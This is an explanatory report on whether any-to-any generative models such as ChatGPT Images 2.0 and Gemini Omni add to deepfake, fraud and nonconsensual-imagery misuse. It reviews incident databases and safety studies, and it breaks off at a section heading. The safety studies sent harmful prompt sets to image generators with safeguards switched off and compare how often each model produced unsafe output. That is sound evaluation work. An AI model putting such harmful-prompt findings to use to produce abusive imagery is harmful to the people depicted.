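# Do any-to-any generative models change the misuse picture beyond text?

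## What is an any-to-any model, and what is new about it?

An any-to-any model is a generative AI system that can accept several forms of content as input and produce several forms as output. Researchers call these forms modalities, and the main ones are text, images, audio and video. In one conversation, a user can upload a photograph, ask for a change to it, and then ask for a short film that begins from the altered picture. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interprets the requests and directs the output. The term covers single networks and products that combine several networks but work as one system.

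Before any-to-any models, each medium had its own tools. By 2023, one program could make an image from a written description, and another could clone a voice, which means using a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. Video generators improved quickly over the next two years. Some users used these tools for fraud, harassment and false evidence, often by making deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Misuse of generated media therefore predates any-to-any models, and the difficulty is working out what they add to it.

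### How one system handles several media

A network needs a photograph and a sentence in the same numerical form to process them together. An encoder converts each input by cutting it into small units called tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. An image token usually stands for a small patch of the picture, and an audio token for a fraction of a second. The system represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers that places related content close together. For example, Google sells an embedding model that maps text, images, video, audio and PDFs into one shared space, where a photograph of a dog should be near the word "dog".

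Google also bills developers by the token, so its price list shows roughly how much larger some media are than others. A second of audio counts as 25 tokens, a generated image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 1,120, and a second of high-definition (720p) video as 5,792. These are billing units and may not exactly match the number of tokens the network uses.

The tokens then pass through a transformer, the network design that underlies most language models. Its central mechanism is attention, which weighs how much each element of a sequence matters to every other, however far apart they are (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Large Language Models*). When patches of a picture sit in the same sequence as words, attention can connect "her coat" with the part of the photograph that shows it. At this stage the model interprets the user's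 request, and it may write out a plan before producing the output.

A decoder turns the result into something a person can see or hear. Many decoders are diffusion models. During training, developers gradually add noise to real images, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's request. Han and colleagues describe how researchers extended the method from images to sound, human motion and 3D objects. The main alternative is autoregressive generation, in which the network predicts the tokens of an image one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. Hybrids are also common. In these, a transformer processes the request or tracks the order of events in a video, and a diffusion model renders the output.

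### One network or several

Developers can combine these parts in two ways. A unified model is one network that both understands and generates more than one modality, so it doesn't have to pass written instructions to a separate generator. The other design connects a language model to image or video generators. The language model reads the conversation, writes an instruction, and calls a generator to carry it out. If the user uploads a photograph, the instruction may omit some of its details, and the generator won't have them unless it also receives the photograph.

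It can be hard for users to tell which design a product uses, because they type into one chat box and get an image back in the same place whichever network produced it. Published descriptions of current products do not settle the question either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a safety document, describes checks on a request before it goes to "the image generation model" and further checks on what reaches "the image generation tool", which suggests a separate component. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI called the system a "generalist model" and declined to tell reporters whether it uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture.

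Google has said a little more about its counterpart, Gemini Omni. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a transformer with "native multimodal support" for text, vision, video and audio inputs. But at launch Google had not disclosed how the architecture relates to Veo 3, its earlier video generator, as The Next Web pointed out in *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026).

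The distinction is not very important for most questions about misuse, since a fake video does the same harm to its victim whether one network made it or three. It matters more to the developer, because each hand-off between components is a convenient place for a safety check.

### What the two leading examples accept and return

Google introduced Gemini Omni in May 2026. *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the launch announcement, describes a model that "can create anything from any input — starting with video". The first release, Omni Flash, accepted text, images, video and audio, though at first it took audio only as a voice reference. It produced only video with sound, and Google promised image and audio output "in time". Google also held back the model's existing ability to change what a person says in an existing video. Users could make an avatar of themselves, but only after recording their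 own face and reading a series of numbers aloud.

Version 1.1 followed in August. For developers, it accepted fewer kinds of input than the launch had suggested. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* (2026) lists text and video as both input and output, images as input only, and audio as "not supported". The videos still have soundtracks, but developers cannot upload a sound file or request one as output. Google's developer guide, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*, adds that the model ignores any sound in a reference video.

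Google released version 1.2 on 5 November. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it offers clips of up to 15 seconds, better visual consistency and more natural speech. Free users could try some of its features through Flow and Google Vids. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (TrustList, 2026), a directory entry compiled from Google's documentation, lists text, images and video as inputs, and video and text as outputs. Half a year after launch, Omni was still a video generator with unusually broad inputs, and its outputs were too limited to fit the any-to-any label.

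ChatGPT Images 2.0 came out on 21 April 2026. It accepts text and images and returns images, inside a chatbot that also answers in text. Its main new feature is a thinking mode, in which the model reasons, and may search the web, before it generates an image. All ChatGPT users received the faster instant mode. The Next Web reported that thinking mode required a paid plan, starting at $20 a month.

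| Product | Accepts | Returns | Size of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Text, images | Images | Up to eight images per prompt in thinking mode |
| Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound | Clips of up to 10 seconds |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash, for developers (August 2026) | Text, images, video | Video with sound, text | Clips of 3 to 10 seconds, which users can extend to 40 |
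| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, for developers (November 2026) | Text, images, video | Video with sound, text | Clips of up to 15 seconds |

### Five possible changes

These products differ from older tools in five ways that could matter for misuse. They can reason about vague requests, edit real photographs through conversation, keep a person or document consistent across several outputs, and match sound to picture. They may also cost less and require less skill. Judging whether any of this has changed actual harm requires incident records and tests, but the products' own documentation shows how far each capability goes.

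Earlier image generators drew roughly what the prompt described, so the user had to know what to describe. OpenAI presents thinking mode as a way to turn "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". Omni also fills in missing details. According to Google's guide, it breaks a scene into several shots, tries to build a story from the prompt and adds a fitting soundtrack unless the user specifies otherwise. One of Google's launch examples is a short prompt for a video with 26 unusual objects, one for each letter of the alphabet, all correctly labelled. Making a convincing fake once required some knowledge of what the real thing looks like, which a model with web search may now supply. The understanding that lets a model fill in these details could also help it recognise a harmful request, so the net effect could be more misuse or less.

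Editing has changed more directly. Google says "every instruction builds on the last", so a user can change the background, then the camera angle, then a single object, without layers, masks or other editing tools. Conversational editing of still images predates Omni. Google released its Nano Banana image model in 2025, and millions of people have used it for tasks such as restoring old photographs. The concern is that an edit starts from a picture of a particular person, who can be identified and whose reputation can be harmed, unlike a generated stranger. Google refuses uploads that contain "certain recognizable people" and does not let users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom edit videos they upload. The first rule probably protects celebrities more than private individuals, because a filter has little means of recognising people who aren't well known.

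A set of fake images that agree with one another is often more persuasive than a single one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* reported that the model can produce up to eight images from one prompt in thinking mode, and that OpenAI intends characters, objects and styles to stay the same across them. Garbled lettering used to give generated documents away, but OpenAI says the new model renders text with about 99% accuracy, a figure that The Next Web treated as still needing independent testing. Before the official release, testers circulated a fabricated picture of Microsoft's chief executive presenting a chart about browser downloads. Video lags behind, and Google DeepMind's model card for the first Omni release lists complete consistency across edits and perfectly accurate text among the model's weak points.

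Sound is the least settled of the five. Omni generates picture and soundtrack together, and Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts* says that a new character placed in a user's video will match the user's "motion and dialogue seamlessly". This would once have required a separate voice tool and some work to align the lips. But Veo 3, a specialised video generator, already produced video with audio, so any gain is more in control than in combining the two. Google has withheld speech editing, so the public cannot yet try the use of Omni that would matter most for impersonation.

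That leaves cost and skill. Google charged developers about $0.10 per second of 720p video from the first Omni model. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) announced a 30% cut with the November version, and *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash ya está disponible para todos* (ADSLZone, 2026) gives the new rate as $0.07. A 15-second clip is 15 × 5,792 = 86,880 tokens of video and costs 15 × $0.07 = $1.05. The table compares that with the rates for Google's specialised generators on its August price list, at 720p where the rate depends on resolution. The right-hand column is 15 times the rate, since not every model makes a 15-second clip in one go.

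| Google model | Type | Price per second | Price of 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 2 | Specialised video | $0.35 | $5.25 |
| Veo 3 | Specialised video | $0.40 | $6.00 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | Specialised video | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Specialised video | $0.05 | $0.75 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Any-to-any | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Any-to-any | $0.07 | $1.05 |

Video has become much cheaper, but any-to-any models did not cause the fall. The cheapest model in the table is a specialised one, and Omni only matched the price of Veo 3.1 Fast until the November cut. OpenAI's new model also costs developers more than its predecessor for a high-quality square image ($0.211 against $0.133), although a low-quality one costs less than a cent, according to The Decoder. If these systems lower a barrier, it is more likely to be skill than price. Google claims in *Omni experts share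 what excites them most about the model* (Lanquist, 2026) that Omni makes video editing "as easy as having a conversation". That is a company's description of its own product and does not measure what beginners can achieve, but a tool that takes plain instructions does remove much of what a novice would otherwise have to learn.

### Marginal risk and the right comparison

The price table is a small example of thinking about marginal risk, the harm that a new tool adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea for AI models. It asked how much extra risk open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, create relative to closed models or to older technology such as web search. It built on a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*,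 which had already urged practitioners to think in these terms, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

Kapoor and colleagues turned that advice into a six-step procedure. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without the new model and the defences that society already has, before looking for evidence of added risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily new defences could meet that added risk and to state the assessment's uncertainties and assumptions.

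Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to sexual images made without consent. The existing risk was high. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and later face-swapping software; one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Even so, they found that open image models added considerably to the risk. Users could adapt a model to depict a specific person, and once somebody had shared the adapted version, people without expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop. Defence also looked hard, because the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. For software that finds security flaws automatically, the same procedure led them to conclude that the added risk was low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too.

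Few studies go through all the steps. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse, on subjects including voice-cloning scams and disinformation, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies could not, on their own, demonstrate an increase in risk, but not that they were wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparison with existing tools and observes that most evaluations do not do this systematically.

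Kapoor and colleagues had open models in mind, but they allowed for other points of reference, and the choice of reference largely decides the answer here. The fair comparison is with the specialised tools available between 2023 and 2025, because hardly anyone who wanted to deceive or harass people in 2025 was limited to a chatbot that produces only text. They could already draft a script with a chatbot, clone a voice with one service and generate video with another. Combining these abilities in an any-to-any model adds only less work in moving between tools, closer agreement between the outputs, and perhaps more people able to attempt such misuse at all. A comparison with a text-only chatbot would make any-to-any models look like a dramatic change, because every fake face, cloned voice and invented video would count as new.

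Without a fixed baseline, the method can also miss gradual change. If analysts compare each new model only with the one released a few months earlier, every step looks small, and a large change can build up without appearing in any single assessment. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of yet. A low marginal risk also does not mean that the overall risk is low. If specialised tools already cause serious harm, a new model that only matches them adds little by this measure, but the existing harm continues.

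## What do incident records show about misuse by medium?

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes misuse before any-to-any models arrived, which provides a baseline for judging what they add. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, Jigsaw (a Google unit that studies online threats) and Google.org (the company's charitable arm), collected media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used keyword searches and a tool that scans news sites, blogs and social networks. After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories, they had 191 cases.

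Nearly nine in ten of these cases involved people using a system's ordinary abilities to cause harm, for instance by cloning a voice. The rest were attacks on AI systems themselves, almost all of them research demonstrations. The table shows the six most common tactics in the larger group and how often the researchers linked each to a medium. One case could involve several tactics.

| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video |
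|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| Running accounts for invented people | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Fabricating evidence, events or documents | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Making sexual images of adults without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Altering or reusing a person's likeness | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All ten tactics | 86 | 78 | 51 | 43 |

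Impersonation mostly used sound and video (49 of 56 links), as in the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. Fabrication mostly used still images and text (28 of 34 links), as in the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon. ChatGPT Images 2.0 makes no sound and Google has withheld speech editing from Omni, so any change these products have made to misuse should appear first in fabricated pictures and documents and in sexual images, and later in voice impersonation.

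The most common goal was to influence public opinion, at 27%. Making money came second at 21%, including through paid nudification, which uses AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear nude. Fraud accounted for 18% and harassment for 6%. Marchal and colleagues judged that most of the misuse required minimal technical expertise. If they were right, specialised tools had already removed much of the skill barrier by early 2024, leaving less for any-to-any models to remove.

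Marchal and Xu (2024) acknowledged that *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* did not directly compare generative AI misuse with older methods such as ordinary photo editing, which anecdotal evidence suggested were still more common. Most of the cases in the study involved models that take only text prompts. The researchers expected models that can work from a user's own images and video to bring new patterns of misuse, but they had too few such cases to study.

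### The record since 2024

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University later produced a larger breakdown by medium. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), they read and classified 499 incidents from two public databases. The systems at fault produced text in 219 incidents, images in 93, video in 76, audio in 49 and more than one medium in 62. Text leads partly because the sample includes accidents, which the 2024 study left out, such as lawyers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. In every category except text, malicious use was the most common cause.

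The "multimedia" label describes an incident's output, so the 62 incidents with that label are not a reliable measure of any-to-any misuse. Someone could have produced the same output with one tool for voices and another for video. The study also came out a year before Google introduced Omni.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains from news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 296 deepfake incidents in it between March 2017 and September 2025. There were almost none until the end of 2022, and the number surged in 2023. By 2025, synthetic media made up about half of all new incidents. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for that year, of which 179 involved fake audio, video or images. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 used deepfakes. According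 to Time, reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022.

The pace of new entries picked up again in mid-2026. *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's quarterly review, listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), and Atherton counted 108 for the following three months. The total was 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July, according to Atherton's May and August reviews. Between those last two periods, scams rose from 22 entries to 27 and synthetic sexual imagery from 11 to 12. Both fell slightly as a share of the total, although Atherton had redrawn some of the categories in between.

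The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the largest collection. Its monitor listed about 16,379 AI incidents and "hazards" (events that could plausibly have led to harm) in mid-July 2026 and about 17,048 by mid-September. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts them into 14 themes, one of which is synthetic media. Neither these themes nor Atherton's categories separate pictures from voices or video, so neither can be used to extend the Carnegie Mellon breakdown into 2026.

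### How an incident gets into a database

People submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors review them and group reports of the same event under one number. The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters them into events. Language models then pick out the events that involve harm or potential harm from AI, and another model checks whether each one matches an existing entry.

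Both databases depend on the press. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a database as a funnel in which somebody must recognise that AI was involved, somebody must report the incident, and the database must pick up the report. The biases at each stage multiply. If one kind of incident has a 50% chance of passing each stage and another has an 80% chance, their overall chances are 0.5³ ≈ 13% and 0.8³ ≈ 51%. The second kind would appear about four times as often in the database even if both were equally common.

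Recognising that AI was used is probably the hardest stage for voice cloning. A parent who pays a caller with their daughter's voice may never learn that the voice was synthetic, and a phone call usually leaves no recording for a journalist to examine. Of the 108 titles in Atherton's list for November 2025 to January 2026, about 62 concern synthetic pictures, voices or video, but only two mention a voice. Yet *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) names scam calls with cloned voices as one of the main harms deepfakes have caused since 2022, citing evidence that includes complaints to the FBI. The small number of audio incidents in press-based records is therefore weak evidence that audio misuse is rare. Victims and reporters may also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for a fake that somebody made by hand. Atherton's titles allow for this with words such as "purportedly".

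The press also covers famous victims more than others. Raza argues that one fake video of a head of state brings international coverage, while sexual images that teenagers make of classmates, or scam calls to families, mostly reach the public as totals in annual reports. Many of these images also circulate in private chats that reporters cannot see. Five of the 108 titles involve fake versions of Elon Musk. Some of that concentration is real, because scammers choose faces that people know, but a famous name also makes a local fraud more newsworthy.

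Changes in attention also distort trends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, and that routine incidents may get less coverage as they become familiar. For example, a local newspaper may not report a town's fifth voice-cloning scam.

Incident counts also depend on language and editorial effort. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media. Atherton has been trying to correct this by searching Balkan news sources, which is why the batch for May to July 2026 contains a large group of fake political videos from Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of that batch's 27 scam entries have dates before May 2026, and one dates from 2020, so part of the rise from 109 entries to 148 reflects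 a more thorough search for older incidents.

Repeated coverage is easier to correct. As of March 2026, the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, or about four reports each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Counting reports would therefore overstate the number of events about fourfold. Report counts are also an unreliable guide to public interest because, as *From Incidents to Insights* explains, one contributor often submits many reports for a single incident.

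The OECD's automated process has more trouble with duplicates. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles about the same event are likely to become a new entry. It can also count a general news story as an incident. For example, OECD's *Cybercriminals Weaponize AI for Global Phishing and Deepfake Scams* (2026) is a single entry about Interpol's work against AI scams worldwide.

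In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the OECD's data with two other collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, removed events in which no harm occurred, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Only 6,129 of them came from the OECD's monitor, whose website showed about 17,000 incidents and hazards at the time.

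### Tracing an incident to a tool

Deepfake incidents surged in 2023, about three years before ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Omni came out, so any-to-any models could at most have sustained or accelerated a rise that was already under way. Abraham and colleagues place the turning point even earlier. They adjusted the counts for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake", and for the availability of tools, using the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. After these adjustments, the level of risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The exact month is uncertain because GitHub popularity is a crude measure of how much people use a tool.

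To test whether they did so, we would need to know which tool made each fake, but the records seldom identify it. Of the roughly 62 titles about synthetic media from November 2025 to January 2026, three (about 5%) name the system responsible. Two name Grok, xAI's chatbot, and the third names OpenDream, an image-generation platform. The full entries may identify a few more. When the tool is unknown, the AI Incident Database uses a placeholder. Its page *Deepfake technology* lists that phrase as the "developer" behind both the Pentagon picture and a 2026 investment scam. Another placeholder is "Unknown generative AI tools".

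The few identified tools are not representative of the rest. Grok posted its sexualised pictures in public replies on X, where anyone could see which tool had made them. Someone who makes a fake on a home computer and sends it through a private chat leaves reporters much less evidence. Li and colleagues found that every nudification tool they could identify was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. That suggests that specialised tools did much of this damage before 2025, but it is little evidence about cases where the tool remained unknown.

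Companies rarely fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the financial filings of the companies that had provided or used the AI systems, and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). The low figure is not surprising, because these filings exist to inform investors. Even when an incident record names a company, that company may have carried the fake rather than provided the model that made it, as with scam advertisements on Facebook.

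### What would settle the matter

Incidents involving self-driving cars are better recorded. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the cars' mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The monthly figures from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

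They also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.06. Press reports tracked car crashes poorly, so they are unlikely to do better with private images and phone calls.

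Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. For synthetic media, the equivalent would be the number of harmful incidents per million images, clips or recordings that each tool produces. Investigators would need to collect cases from police, banks and victim hotlines, including those not covered by newspapers, and record when each event happened. They would also need to trace each file to its generator through a hidden watermark, signed information about its origin, or a match with the developer's logs. Developers would have to disclose how much their systems are used, and the same figures would be needed for specialised tools.

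Even this would not fully settle the question of marginal risk. If an any-to-any model appeared in 30% of fraud cases, some of those fraudsters would probably have used a separate voice or video tool without it. Comparing places with different access could help. For example, Omni users in much of Europe cannot edit uploaded videos, so researchers with good victim data could check whether fakes based on real footage rose faster elsewhere after the launch. Differences in law and policing would complicate the comparison, but it would come closer to isolating the model's effect than a worldwide count of news stories.

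Nobody yet collects such data for synthetic media. The OECD is developing a system that would let people submit incidents directly in a common format, and it plans to add court rulings. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, the reports go to the authorities, not the public.

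## Does understanding the request make an image generator riskier?

Incident records seldom identify the tool behind a fake, so researchers cannot use them to compare any-to-any (or "unified") models with older generators. A team at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, instead sent the same harmful requests to unified models and diffusion models and counted the harmful images each produced. In their study, presented at CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference, the unified models produced more, and the team concluded that this was because they understood the requests better. Other studies also link capability to harmful output, but not only in unified models, and differences in training data probably explain part of the gap.

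### What the CISPA study found

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open unified models (Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U) and two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model from Stability AI. The researchers collected 1,184 prompts meant to produce sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful or political images, mostly from the anonymous message board 4chan and from Lexica, a site that hosts AI images with their prompts. Each of the seven models made ten images per prompt, for a total of 82,880. The researchers switched off all external safeguards, so the results describe the models and not the products built around them.

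OpenAI's moderation classifier then labelled every image as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 400 images, it agreed with human annotators 89.2% of the time. A model's unsafe score is the average share of its images that the classifier labelled unsafe.

The diffusion models produced a smaller share of unsafe images than the unified models on all five sets of prompts. The gap was especially clear on 30 long, detailed prompts, where the share was 0.200 and 0.280 for the two versions of Stable Diffusion and between 0.300 (TokenFlow) and 0.613 (Janus Pro) for the unified models. Each model made 300 images from these prompts, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced about 84 unsafe images, TokenFlow 90 and Janus Pro 184. The unified models varied a lot, and the best of them, TokenFlow, was barely worse than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

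These scores are more useful for ranking models than for estimating real harm. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 200 open models, found that classifier scores alone substantially overstate practical risk, because some flagged images are garbled or no longer match the request.

Leng and colleagues also scored the images after adding an output filter, which blocks generated images it recognises as explicit. Separately, they scored the images with a second classifier, which agreed with the human labels less often (73.5%). The table gives both results for the long prompts. Its last two columns come from a separate experiment on damaged images.

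| Model | Type | Unsafe score with filter | Unsafe score, second classifier | Damaged images, harmful prompts | Damaged images, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Diffusion | 0.190 | 0.383 | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | Diffusion | 0.150 | 0.337 | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Bagel | Unified | 0.327 | 0.613 | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Janus | Unified | 0.373 | 0.313 | 4.5% | 5.5% |
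| Janus Pro | Unified | 0.443 | 0.657 | 0% | 0% |
| TokenFlow | Unified | 0.300 | 0.397 | 0% | 4.5% |
| VILA-U | Unified | 0.460 | 0.443 | 0% | 0% |

The overall pattern holds, but the two groups overlap. According to the second classifier, Janus was safer than both versions of Stable Diffusion. It was also safer than FLUX.1-schnell, another diffusion model, which scored 0.350. With the filter on, Bagel scored slightly lower than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on a shorter version of the same prompts (0.267 against 0.277).

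### Why the diffusion models scored lower

Leng and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models often failed to draw complicated prompts, returning meaningless patterns or a picture of the prompt's own words. The classifier nearly always marked these damaged images as safe, which lowered the model's unsafe score even though the model had simply failed to draw the prompt.

To test this explanation, the researchers took 50 of the 4chan prompts with complex language and wrote a harmless version of each with the same sentence structure. For the harmful prompts, the diffusion models produced damaged images 66% and 80% of the time, while no unified model did so more than 4.5% of the time. The rates for the harmless versions were almost the same, so the harmful words were not the main cause of the failures.

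The result was even clearer when the researchers translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese. Both diffusion models scored zero because they could not interpret the language, and their images were damaged or unrelated to the request. Stable Diffusion's zero is therefore not evidence that it is safe for Chinese speakers. Janus scored 0.183 and VILA-U 0.243, about half of what they had scored in English even with the filter on.

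Leng and colleagues therefore argue that the unified models appear less safe because they understand more, not because their alignment (the training that teaches a model to avoid harmful output) is worse. They also considered whether unified models make prompts more harmful by adding details of their own. In the supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, they report asking three of the models to rephrase the long prompts and measuring how toxic the wording was. The average toxicity score fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247, which did not support this idea. However, a politely worded prompt can still describe a harmful picture, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what happens when a model reasons before drawing, as ChatGPT Images 2.0 does in thinking mode.

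The damaged images probably explain some of the gap, but how much is unclear. A crude correction is to divide a model's unsafe score by the share of its images that were intact. On the 4chan prompts, using the second classifier, this raises the score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo from 0.076 to 0.076 ÷ (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.22, higher than every unified model except VILA-U. The score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rises from 0.012 to 0.012 ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.06, still lower than all five unified models. The correction probably raises the scores too much, because the researchers picked those 50 prompts for their complexity and the other 450 may have caused fewer failures.

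Comprehension also explains little of the difference among the unified models. TokenFlow and Janus Pro both produced intact images for all the harmful prompts in the 50-prompt test, yet Janus Pro's unsafe score on the long prompts was twice TokenFlow's.

### Training data as a rival explanation

One likely reason for TokenFlow's low score is that it cannot produce explicit imagery, as Leng and colleagues mention in a separate experiment. A model that has seen few explicit images will struggle to draw one, however well it understands the request. With the filter, TokenFlow's score on the long prompts stayed at 0.300, while Janus Pro's fell from 0.613 to 0.443.

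The same may be true of the diffusion models. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, the predecessor of the versions in the CISPA study, removed explicit sexual images from its training data, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). If they did the same for version 3.5, its low scores partly reflect that decision. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the models' datasets differ, but they did not control for this difference.

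Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion suggest that such filtering can have a large effect. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) counted search results for three sexual terms associated with each version. It found more than 179,000 for version 1 and 128 for version 2, whose developer had filtered the training data. It found more than 300,000 for SDXL, after the developer appears to have relaxed the filtering. Users may also have disliked version 2 for other reasons, so the counts do not isolate the effect of the filtering.

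In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of unsafe training images by training the same image generator several times and changing only the training images. Each version then made 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit harmful content. With no unsafe images in the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. The figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, to 25.5% at 5%, and to 26.4% at 9.6%. Harmless prompts led to unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training data.

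Changing the training data therefore moved the unsafe rate by about ten percentage points while the architecture stayed the same. An effect of that size would be large enough to explain the two-point gap between TokenFlow and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on the long prompts, but not the 33-point gap between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Janus Pro. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different prompts and classifiers.

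Friedrich and colleagues also found that filtering could not bring the rate close to zero: 13.6% of the output was still unsafe after they discarded every training image that any of four classifiers flagged. They think the generator can assemble harmful scenes from harmless parts. For example, a model that has learned what a knife, a person and a red liquid look like may be able to draw a stabbing without having trained on a violent photograph. Leng and colleagues mean something close to this by comprehension, the ability to combine familiar things to match a prompt, so the two explanations are partly compatible.

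### Capability and architecture

If comprehension raises risk, diffusion models should also become riskier as they improve. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open generators on 6,432 harmful prompts, after rewriting the prompts to make their meaning clear. Each generator made two images per prompt, and a prompt counted as successful if either image showed the intended harm. The success rate was 79.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the least capable model, and 90.3% for HiDream, the most capable. The models' capability and risk rankings have a correlation of about 0.8.

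Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate here, at 92.3%, and Janus Pro, the riskiest model on the CISPA team's long prompts, came fourth at 88.8%. Clearer prompts may have removed the handicap that diffusion models had in the CISPA study. But the researchers here kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and another diffusion model, FLUX, which inflates the results for both. Without those two models, the correlation between capability and risk rises to about 0.94, so this selection did not create the trend.

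The results by category also suggest that training data matters. Janus Pro was riskier than Stable Diffusion 3 for explicit pornography (97.4% against 83.4%), but less risky for images of political figures (82.6% against 96.5%). We would expect roughly this pattern if the developers of Stable Diffusion had removed sexual images from its training data but kept political ones.

Friedrich and colleagues found a similar trend when they tested 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Newer models understand prompts better, but their developers may also have filtered the data less carefully, and we can't separate these causes using the trend alone.

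*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between the image-generation ability of four open unified models and their rate of harmful images. However, the averaged rates in the paper's table give a correlation of about −0.3, and only the rates for plain text-to-image requests give a figure close to 0.53. Four models are also too few to support a conclusion in either direction.

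Capability therefore seems to predict risk better than architecture does. The CISPA result is less of a reason to worry about unified models in particular, because a diffusion model that understood language better would probably lose the same accidental protection.

### Images that detectors miss

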